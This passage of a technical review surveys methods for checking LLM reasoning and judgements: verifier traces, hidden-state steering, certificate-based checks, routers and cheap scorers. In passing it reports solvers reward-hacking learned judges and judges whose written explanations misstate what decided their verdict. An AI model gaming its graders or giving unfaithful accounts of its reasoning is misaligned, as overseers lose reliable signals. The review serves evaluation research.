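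Gemini 3 Pro had the best result, at 5.6%, but it wrote the reasons it was compared with and graded itself. A judge may also score worse under this method for giving a good reason that is missing from the reference.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, instead split human experts' reviews into separate points and measured what share of those points each judge found. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the better response about equally often, but o3-mini's share was almost 50% lower. In one example, a user asked for advertisements with a limit of 100, which the experts took to mean characters. o3-mini listed the better response's heading, "Under 100 Characters", as a strength. o3 checked the lengths and pointed out that the other response never named the product. Even the best judges found only about 40% of the experts' points.

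Training on verdicts alone can make the reasons worse. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B this way, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with wrong reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. When they instead rewarded the model only when both the verdict and the reasons were right, accuracy reached 76.3% and the share with wrong reasons fell to 29.2%. Wang and colleagues also found that training on verdicts alone lowered agreement with experts' reasons, and that rewarding the reasons too raised it from 25% to 37%.

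These are judgements of preference, which can have several valid reasons. A mathematical error is easier to confirm, but the incentive is the same whenever the reward depends only on the verdict, as it did for Heimdall.

### One wrong step can affect the next

When a model judges every step in a trace, it reads its earlier judgements before making the next one, so the judgements aren't independent. Khalifa and colleagues observed that ThinkPRM tends to mark sound steps as incorrect after objecting to an earlier one, which they call step label interference. They don't measure how often this happens.

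ThinkPRM's training may contribute. Its example traces stopped at the first mistake, so it wasn't trained to recognise a sound step after a faulty one.

The first error reported in the trace is better evidence than later ones. If the first objection is mistaken, the rest may be too. A solver that tries to fix every step marked wrong could damage correct work, so it may be safer to fix the first error and run the check again.

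### Whether the verdict comes before the reasons

A model could lean towards a verdict first, then write reasons to fit it. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, suspected this after reading Qwen3-8B's failed checks. In one of them, the solution being checked simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44 instead of x + 59. The verifier repeated the solution's working and accepted it without recalculating.

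They looked for the leaning in the hidden state at the paragraph break just before the verifier discusses a step. To isolate it, they sampled 16 traces for each of 500 faulty solutions and kept the solutions that some traces accepted and others rejected at the right step. They then subtracted the average hidden state before wrong acceptances from the average before correct rejections:

strictness direction = mean(before correct rejection) − mean(before wrong acceptance)

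Adding a multiple of this difference at every paragraph break made the verifier stricter. On competition problems, the best setting cut acceptances of faulty solutions by 33.3%. A second direction, built from correct solutions, made the verifier more lenient and cut rejections of correct solutions by 56.5%. The effect was strongest around layer 22 of 36. When the changes were applied everywhere, the stricter verifier caught more errors but rejected more correct solutions, and the more lenient one did the opposite.

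The explanations changed along with the verdicts. In the example above, the stricter verifier worked out x + 59 and named the faulty arithmetic. The experiment shows that something present before the verifier writes a paragraph influences both the reasons and the verdict in it. The stricter verifier may still have needed to write out the sum to find the error, so the experiment doesn't show that the writing is unnecessary. The verifier's leaning toward a verdict also isn't fixed by the solution alone, because the researchers built the direction from solutions that had each received both verdicts.

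A more direct test is to cut the trace short and read the answer. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) did this with a distilled model that answers medical questions. The researchers let the model finish, noted its answer, then cut the reasoning after each step and measured the probability of that answer. The results ruled out the simple account that the model chose first and justified later, which would have made the probability high before any reasoning and kept it high throughout.

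*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) also found that distilled models often changed their answer after reasoning, while ordinary instruction-tuned models more often justified the answer they already had. But much of a trace can come too late to affect the answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), reasoning models often settled on an answer within a single step, and in some cases up to 87% of the tokens came afterwards. Changing numbers in the steps before that point affected the answer.

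All three experiments tested solvers. A verdict is a simpler choice, so a model might settle on it sooner. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), for example, models' decisions to refuse or comply were often readable early, and the reasoning mostly justified them. But the safety judge whose confidence Chegini and colleagues tracked through a trace first leaned towards the opposite of its final verdict.

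None of this shows that the stated error caused the verdict. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* found that reasoning can influence an answer and still misdescribe how the model reached it. A stronger test would be to edit the stated reason. In the cable-bill trace, a researcher could replace the objection to the $8 price with a statement that the price is right, then delete everything after it, because a verdict token mostly repeats whatever conclusion is already written. If the model continued from there and still answered "No" without finding the error again, the objection probably didn't decide the verdict.

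*Opening LLM Judges* (2026) instead intervened on the internal states of 41 judges. The researchers swapped the two answers, copied the internal state at the point of decision from the swapped run into the original run, and recorded the shallowest layer at which this usually flipped the verdict. This locates the decision among the layers, but it can't separate the trace's influence from that of the answers.

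Some explanations can't have caused the verdict because the model writes them afterwards. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, asked five small judge models for a verdict and then a short explanation. They showed each judge two equivalent summaries and changed only the labels naming the summaries' sources. The explanations changed substantially even when the verdict stayed the same. After seeing corrected labels, the judges revised 76 to 85% of their verdicts. When they had to write notes with quotations before scoring, and score using only those notes, they revised 5 to 22%. Equivalent summaries make verdicts easy to sway, so these rates would probably be lower where one answer is clearly better.

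A model can also recognise that evidence conflicts but fail to use this in its verdict. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave judges claims with evidence on both sides and let them answer "conflicting". Four judges still chose one side on 21 to 48% of the claims in one test set. When Xu separately asked two of them whether the evidence was mixed, they recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the claims they had got wrong. A good answer to a follow-up question is therefore weak evidence of what the judge relied on for its verdict.

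### Checks that other people can rerun

A reader doesn't have to trust a trace if it includes a check that anyone can repeat. For arithmetic, the verifier can write a line of code and run it. A program that simplifies (x − 16 + 100) − 25 returns x + 59 regardless of the verifier's bias. Running code should be especially useful for small models that calculate unreliably, but the verifier still has to choose the right calculation. On the cable bill, code that takes 80% of $10 would return $8 and seem to confirm the mistake.

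*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extended this idea to long computer tasks. One model lists the claims in a solver's work, and others decide what to check, run the checks and review the results. The model that sets the final requirements is given the task but not the solver's account, so the solver can't narrow its own goal. An ordinary program then computes the verdict from the reviewed results by fixed rules, and a missing or failed check never counts as a pass. The output is a certificate that records each check and its evidence.

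In one task, the solver had to write fast code for finding a matrix's largest eigenvalue and its eigenvector. The code passed the benchmark's tests, but the verifier tried 4,083 inputs and found a two-by-two matrix, with some entries around 10²³, for which rounding made the code return a wrong vector. The verifier saved the matrix and the output, so anyone can confirm the error by running the code. Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking, but it could also be an ordinary numerical bug.

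They also used the certificates to choose among five attempts at each task on Terminal-Bench 2.1. On the 36 tasks with both passing and failing attempts, choosing by certificate succeeded on 30, compared with 24 for Kwok and colleagues' scoring method using the same model. The best published version of that method, which used a different model, succeeded on about 28. A task counted as a success if any top-ranked attempt passed, which favours a method that produces more ties.

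Returning the errors to the solver also helped. With the verifier attached, the same agent solved 11 of 12 FrontierMath problems instead of 8, 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks instead of 63, and 45 of 50 security tasks instead of 37. The runs took about ten times as long, and the researchers did not compare this feedback with an ordinary written critique.

Models still choose and review the checks, so a certificate can be wrong. In one task, which asked for the fifth most relevant document in a list, the verifier checked the solver's answer against the solver's own faulty ranking and approved it. A stronger model avoided that mistake, but both models rejected a correct video-processing program because it imported a standard module the task had not listed. In each case, a reader could find the cause in the certificate.

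### Auditing a verifier that gives only a verdict

A verdict-only process verifier can flag a step but doesn't give a reason, and an outcome verifier can't flag individual steps. Because neither explains its verdict, they can't mislead a reviewer with an explanation, but they also give the solver little help in fixing the solution.

An auditor can still test what changes the score. On the cable bill, they could correct the $8 price and the results that depend on it, then see whether the score rises. They could also reword the solution without changing its mathematics and see whether the score stays the same. Montgomery and colleagues' small verifier scored about 19 solutions a second, so it could score hundreds of these variants in less than a minute. The same tests work on a trace verifier, but each variant needs a new trace, and sampling can change the verdict even when the edit doesn't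 matter.

These tests can expose a general weakness, such as a preference for confident wording. They are less useful to someone who has to justify one rejection, because a score that falls after an edit doesn't show that the original step was wrong. That person has to check the solution independently.

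## Ways to keep part of the benefit at lower cost

On most items, a written check doesn't change whether the verdict is right. With Jayarao and colleagues' 4B judge, it made a difference on fewer than one pair in five, even in mathematics and code. A developer who could predict which items would be affected could skip the written check on the rest. Another option is to have compute-heavy verifiers label a set of examples and then train a small scorer on their labels. A solution can also be judged without any verifier text, from the hidden states that the solver computed while writing it.

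### Deciding in advance which items need a trace

Zhang and colleagues compared Qwen3 judges with and without reasoning in *Reasoning Is Not Free*. They also built a router, RACER, that decides for each item whether the judge should reason. An embedding model turns the question and the two responses into a list of numbers, which a four-layer neural network converts into a probability that the judge should reason.

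To get training data, the researchers ran the judge in both modes on 40,000 pairs, half of them from mathematics and code. They recorded whether each verdict was right and how many tokens it took. The router has to solve this problem:

maximise E[r(z, a)], subject to E[c(z, a)] ≤ C

Here z is the item and a is the mode. The reward r is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The cost c is measured in units of one judgement without reasoning, and C limits the average cost per item, so the router can exceed C on some items if it stays below it on others. If reasoning takes six units, as it roughly did for the 4B and 8B judges, a budget of 4 allows reasoning on 60% of items. For the 1.7B judge, where reasoning took about 19 units, the same budget allows it on only 17%.

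Training enforces the budget through a penalty weight, λ, which rises when the router exceeds the budget. The router favours reasoning when the expected gain in accuracy is larger than λ times the extra budget that reasoning uses. If λ is 0.02 and reasoning uses five extra units, it has to raise the chance of a right verdict by more than 10 percentage points.

A router trained on one mix of questions may do badly on another, either by choosing the wrong mode or by overspending. RACER guards against this by training on pessimistic versions of its own data. It gives more weight to examples that the judge gets wrong when it works out accuracy, and more weight to expensive examples when it works out cost:

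accuracy weight of example i ∝ exp((average reward − r_i) / τ)

cost weight of example i ∝ exp((c_i − average cost) / τ)

A smaller τ makes training more pessimistic. A wrong verdict counts 2.7 times as much as a right one at τ = 1, and 7.4 times as much at τ = 0.5. These weights approximate the worst mix of examples within a set distance of the original data. They can prepare the router for a larger share of hard or compute-heavy questions, but not for kinds of questions missing from the training data.

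In one test, the researchers trained the router on safety data, where reasoning took 3.4 times as many tokens, and used it on a set where reasoning took 4.7 times as many. The cost weights kept the router within budget but lost some accuracy. When the new items needed fewer tokens than the training data, every version stayed within budget and the accuracy weights gave the best results. Zhang and colleagues warn that preparing for very large changes makes the router too cautious, so it skips useful reasoning.

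RACER matched or beat a judge that always reasons, at about half the cost, on data similar to its training data. On three separate benchmarks with a budget of 4, it reached 72.2% with the 1.7B judge, 85.8% with the 4B and 90.0% with the 8B, using between 3.4 and 3.9 units per item. The best of three earlier routers was 0.6 to 1.1 points behind with each judge. Some of that lead comes from using more of the budget, since the closest router used slightly less with the 1.7B and 8B judges.

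With the two larger judges, RACER kept most or all of the gain from reasoning, but it kept only about a quarter with the smallest, whose budget allowed reasoning on few items. These estimates assume that the paper's averages for RACER and for a judge that always reasons weight the benchmarks in the same way.

The router's main weakness is probably its input. An embedding can show that an item is a mathematics question, but it is unlikely to capture a detail like the word "each" in the cable-bill problem. RACER can therefore learn which kinds of item benefit from a trace more easily than it can learn which solutions contain a hidden error.

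### Checking quickly first

A system can also make a few quick checks of the solution and reason at length only if they disagree. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Solve-Detect-Verify*, built a verifier called FlexiVe that works this way:

1. It checks the whole solution k times with its thinking phase skipped. Each check gives a short analysis and the number of the first faulty step, or −1 if it finds none.
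2. It counts how many checks gave the most common result.
3. If that share reaches a threshold, it returns the result.
4. Otherwise it runs one long check for every eight quick ones, with a minimum of one, and the long checks decide.

Suppose six of eight quick checks find an error at step 4 and the other two find no error. Agreement is 75%, so one long check would run with a threshold of 80% but not with one of 70%.

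Quick checks, which skip the thinking phase, need training to be useful. Without it, they used 27 to 40 times fewer tokens than long checks, but only 39 to 56% of the errors they reported were real. Zhong and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter R1 distillation with GRPO on about 1,500 examples of faulty and sound reasoning. The reward was 1 for naming the right step, minus a penalty for length. The penalty favored brief answers on correct solutions and allowed longer analysis of faulty ones. The training used only quick checks but also improved the long ones.

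On ProcessBench, the average F1 for finding the first error was as follows:

| Setting | Average F1 |
| --- | --- |
| 32 quick checks, long checks if they disagree | 79.7 |
| 128 quick checks, long checks if they disagree | 80.8 |
| 64 long checks on every solution | 86.3 |

Quadrupling the number of quick checks added only 1.1 points, leaving them 5.5 points behind the long checks. This is probably because quick checks often make the same mistake. If nearly all of them miss an error, they agree, and the system never starts the long check that might have found it. Using a small number of quick checks still saves many tokens. On the MATH part, FlexiVe with eight quick checks scored higher than the untrained distillation and wrote about a third as many tokens.

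The full system also saves tokens on the solver's side. Whenever the solver writes a hesitation word such as "hmm", the system pauses it, adds a prompt about whether the solution is complete, and compares the solver's probabilities for "Yes" and "No". If "Yes" is more likely, the solver stops and FlexiVe checks the solution. If FlexiVe finds an error, the solver gets the analysis and writes one new solution, which the system accepts without another check.

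With the 14-billion-parameter distilled model as the solver and eight quick checks, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 56.6% to 73.3% with 4% fewer tokens than the solver alone. On the 2025 AIME, accuracy rose from 43.3% to 50.0%. On a set of Chinese olympiad problems, it stayed at 55.5% with 20% fewer tokens. Stopping early without verification saved 57% of the tokens on that set but lowered accuracy to 44.4%, so the verifier recovered the accuracy lost by stopping early.

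The AIME gains amount to five and two problems, and in another experiment a single run of the system reached only 67.5% on the 2024 exam. Part of the improvement may also come from simply having a second attempt, which the solver alone doesn't get. With 16 solutions per problem, accuracy on the 2024 exam passed 83%. *Solve-Detect-Verify* (2026), the published version, reports 83.3% with significantly fewer tokens than strong baselines.

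Zhong and colleagues chose k and the agreement threshold by trial and did not test how much the results depend on them. Their token counts also leave out the time the system spends pausing and switching modes.

### Training a small scorer on expensive verdicts

In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) combined up to 33 open verifiers into a system called Weaver, then trained a small model to reproduce its scores. The verifiers included verdict-only reward models and language models that reasoned before answering.

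The verifiers vary greatly in quality, so a plain average lets poor ones drown out good ones. Weighting them properly would normally require many labelled solutions. Weaver instead estimates each verifier's reliability from how often the verifiers agree. It first turns every score into "accept" or "reject" and drops the least useful verifiers. Let p be the share of solutions that are correct, a_i the chance that verifier i accepts a correct solution, and b_i the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If the verifiers make their errors independently, then

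P(i and j both accept) = p × a_i × a_j + (1 − p) × b_i × b_j

The left side is a count, and a labelled sample of about 1% of the questions gives p. Many pairs of verifiers provide enough equations to estimate every a and b. Weaver combines the verdicts with Bayes' rule. Suppose half of all solutions are correct, verifier 1 accepts 90% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones, and verifier 2 accepts 60% of correct solutions and 50% of wrong ones. If verifier 1 accepts a solution and verifier 2 rejects it, the odds that it is correct are (0.9 / 0.2) × (0.4 / 0.5) = 3.6 to 1, a probability of 78%. A plain average of the two verdicts would give 50%.

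The independence assumption is only roughly true. Adding verifiers brought diminishing gains, which the researchers attribute to shared biases on hard examples. Even so, with 100 solutions per question from Llama 3.3 70B, Weaver picked a correct answer 87.7% of the time on average over four benchmarks, compared with 72.2% for a majority vote.

Running the whole ensemble on every solution takes far more compute than writing the solutions, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained ModernBERT-Large, a text model with about 400 million parameters, to predict Weaver's probability from the question and the response without writing anything. They trained it on part of each benchmark and tested it on held-out data from the same benchmark. The table also gives results for a single attempt and a majority vote from their main experiment.

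| | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single attempt | 78.0% | 42.9% | 82.6% | 69.9% |
| Majority vote | 83.0% | 47.4% | 84.1% | 74.4% |
| Small scorer, trained on 5% | 78.4% | 42.6% | 83.5% | 69.2% |
| Small scorer, trained on 20% | 83.9% | 52.7% | 87.6% | 76.8% |
| Small scorer, trained on 80% | 91.4% | 71.8% | 93.1% | 87.8% |
| Full ensemble | 93.4% | 73.2% | 94.9% | 90.2% |

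With 80% of the data, the small scorer is 1.4 to 2.4 points below the full ensemble and keeps about 98% of its accuracy. With 5% of the data, it is no better than taking the solver's first attempt. It needs about 20% to beat a majority vote on all four benchmarks.

This dependence on training data makes it doubtful that the scorer would work on new tasks. If it had learned a general way of checking solutions, a few examples from each benchmark should have helped somewhat. Saad-Falcon and colleagues call the small models task-specific in one place and generalizable in another, but the experiment supports only the first description, because the training and test data always came from the same benchmark.

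The paper reports that the small scorer cuts verification compute by 99.97% compared with the ensemble. Its printed totals for 100 solutions are 35.35 exaFLOPs (10¹⁸ operations each) with the ensemble and 1.01 with the small scorer, a reduction of 97%. The two percentages are consistent if the totals cover both generation and verification, with generation taking about 1 exaFLOP. That would also fit the paper's statement that the scorer adds 0.57% to generation compute.

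### Training on the verdicts of a trace verifier

Weaver's labels combine verdicts from trace verifiers and reward models, so the experiment can't show how well a small scorer would learn from a trace verifier alone. The score-only judges that Liu and colleagues trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b are a closer test. These judges agreed well with gpt-oss-120b, but solvers hacked them anyway, so a scorer can copy a trace verifier's verdicts on ordinary responses and still fail on unusual ones.

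Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, trained a model with about 300,000 parameters on the judgements of three language models. The judges rated every reasoning step in 10,734 solutions, and a solution counted as flawed if its average step score was below 0.8. The small model receives an embedding of the solution and seven simple features, such as its length and number of steps. On held-out solutions it had an F1 of 0.86 and took 5 to 10 milliseconds, about 100 times faster than the judges.

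The test solutions came from the same three tasks and three solvers as the training data. Among correct answers, the rate of flawed reasoning ranged from 44% for one solver on GSM8K to 84% for another on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts. A model could therefore get a fair score by recognising the task and the solver's style without finding any errors. The three judges were also 2024 models that were not reasoning-distilled.

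### Reading correctness from the solver's hidden states

A scorer that reads only text has to reconstruct what the solver was doing. The hidden states that the solver computes while writing the solution already contain some of that information.

Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, tested this with a method that has no trained parameters. They recorded the hidden states of every layer at the start and end of the solver's reasoning and subtracted one from the other:

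Δh = h(end of reasoning) − h(start of reasoning)

CLUE averages Δh separately over 10,000 correct and 10,000 wrong solutions. To judge a new solution, it measures how far the solution's Δh is from each average in every layer, then averages the distances across layers. It accepts the solution if its Δh is closer to the correct average than to the wrong one.

The researchers compared CLUE with GPT-4o as a judge. GPT-4o did better when it received the final solution without the reasoning. The "constant verdict" column in the table shows the accuracy of accepting or rejecting every solution, whichever is better, based on the solver's average accuracy.

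| Solver | Test | Constant verdict | GPT-4o | CLUE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nemotron-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 55.0% | 58.6% | 80.9% |
| Nemotron-1.5B | AIME 2025 | 65.0% | 59.2% | 85.2% |
| Polaris-4B | AIME 2024 | 79.2% | 80.1% | 81.1% |
| Polaris-4B | AIME 2025 | 75.4% | 73.0% | 77.7% |

CLUE works well on the weaker solver, but on the stronger one it is only about 2 points better than accepting every solution. GPT-4o is also a weak baseline, since Heimdall reached 94.5% on solutions to 2024 AIME problems, though those came from a different solver.

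The signal is even weaker outside mathematics. On questions from physics, law, finance and other subjects, CLUE correctly judged 60.4% of the smaller solver's solutions, and GPT-4o correctly judged 54.0%. Apparently 2,737 of those 4,000 solutions were wrong, so rejecting every solution would have been right 68% of the time.

CLUE's distances are more useful for narrowing a pool of solutions before a vote. With 64 solutions from Nemotron-1.5B on the 2024 AIME, a plain vote scored 56.7%. A vote among only the 16 solutions closest to the average for correct solutions scored 70.0%, a gain of four problems. For the two larger solvers, the same method gained at most one problem on either AIME exam.

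The method can fail with reasoning-distilled models. With the 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation and Qwen3-4B, choosing by the solver's own hidden states barely matched a plain vote or fell below it. Liang and colleagues attribute this to training by imitation, which uses only correct solutions, whereas reinforcement learning also penalises wrong ones. They got better results by passing the distillation's solutions through Nemotron-1.5B, which was trained with reinforcement learning, and reading that model's hidden states instead. Accuracy was then 80.0%, compared with 76.7% for a vote, a difference of one problem.

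Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, had more success with a distilled solver, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Their verifier is a single trained transformer layer that takes the solver's last-layer hidden states for the final answers of all N solutions together and outputs the probability that each solution is correct. Their result suggests that distilled models do hold information about correctness, but that comparing a solution with two averages is too crude to extract it.

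Some of the layer's attention is restricted to solutions with the same final answer, and some can cover all solutions, so the verifier can learn when agreement is good evidence that an answer is correct. The same design did no better than a simple two-layer network when it was given one solution at a time, so the benefit comes from comparing solutions.

This verifier reached 58.7% in best-of-64 on problems from the AMC 12, an American school competition, compared with 55.2% for the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter step verifier. It also depends less on a program that checks whether two answers are equal. When Kim and colleagues replaced that program with random guesses, its accuracy on another competition set fell from 34.8% to 33.6%, while the accuracy of a vote weighted by a simpler verifier's scores fell from 32.1% to 24.6%.

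Judging 16 finished solutions took 0.006 seconds. GenSelect, in which a language model compares the solutions in writing, took about 130 seconds and was less accurate on all five test sets (35.6% against 46.2% on AIME problems, for example). The comparison is good evidence about time, but it is weak evidence about accuracy because GenSelect used the same 1.5-billion-parameter distillation, which judges very badly without further training.

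Because scoring is fast, the system can also score unfinished solutions. Each time a solver writes "Wait", the system prompts it for its current answer, scores that answer, and stops all the solvers once any answer passes a threshold. On MATH, this used less than half the tokens to match the best accuracy of the verifiers that score solutions one at a time. Scoring time accumulates with each check, reaching 23 seconds for 64 solutions to an AIME problem with no early stop, compared with 119 seconds for the step verifier.

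The gains are clear only with about 16 or more solutions, and all the tests are in mathematics. The researchers also cut solutions off at 4,096 tokens, which is short for this solver, so the results may differ when it can finish its reasoning.

Both methods require access to hidden states, which developers have with an open model but usually not with a commercial one that returns only text. They can instead run the solver's reasoning through a second, open model and read that model's hidden states, but this requires the solver's full written reasoning and an extra pass over it.

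### Comparing the designs

| Method | Training cost | Cost per item | Access needed | Known failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RACER | Judging 40,000 pairs in both modes | 3.4 to 3.9 short judgements, at a budget of 4 | Text, and a judge with switchable reasoning | Overcautious if it prepares for very large changes |
| FlexiVe | Reinforcement learning on about 1,500 examples | k quick checks, plus long ones if they disagree | Text of the solution's steps | Less accurate than long checks on every item |
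| Weaver's small scorer | Running the full ensemble on the training questions | About 0.6% of the compute for generation | Text | Useless with few training questions |
| CLUE | Averaging over 20,000 labelled solutions | Two distances per layer | Hidden states of every layer | Weak on solvers trained by imitation |
| Multi-sequence verifier | About 14,000 labelled solutions, 50 minutes on one graphics card | 0.006 seconds for 16 solutions | Last-layer hidden states | No clear gain below 16 solutions |

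Training compute matters for small workloads. If a judgement with reasoning takes six units of compute and a short one takes one, labelling RACER's 40,000 pairs both ways with the 4B judge takes about 280,000 units. The router then saves about 2.6 units per item compared with always reasoning, so it recovers the labelling compute after roughly 110,000 judgements. Weaver's scorer also saves less on small workloads. A developer who trains it by running the full ensemble on the first 20% of a fixed set of questions saves at most 80% of the verification compute on that set, and gets close to the reported 99.97% only by using the scorer on many more questions of the same kind.
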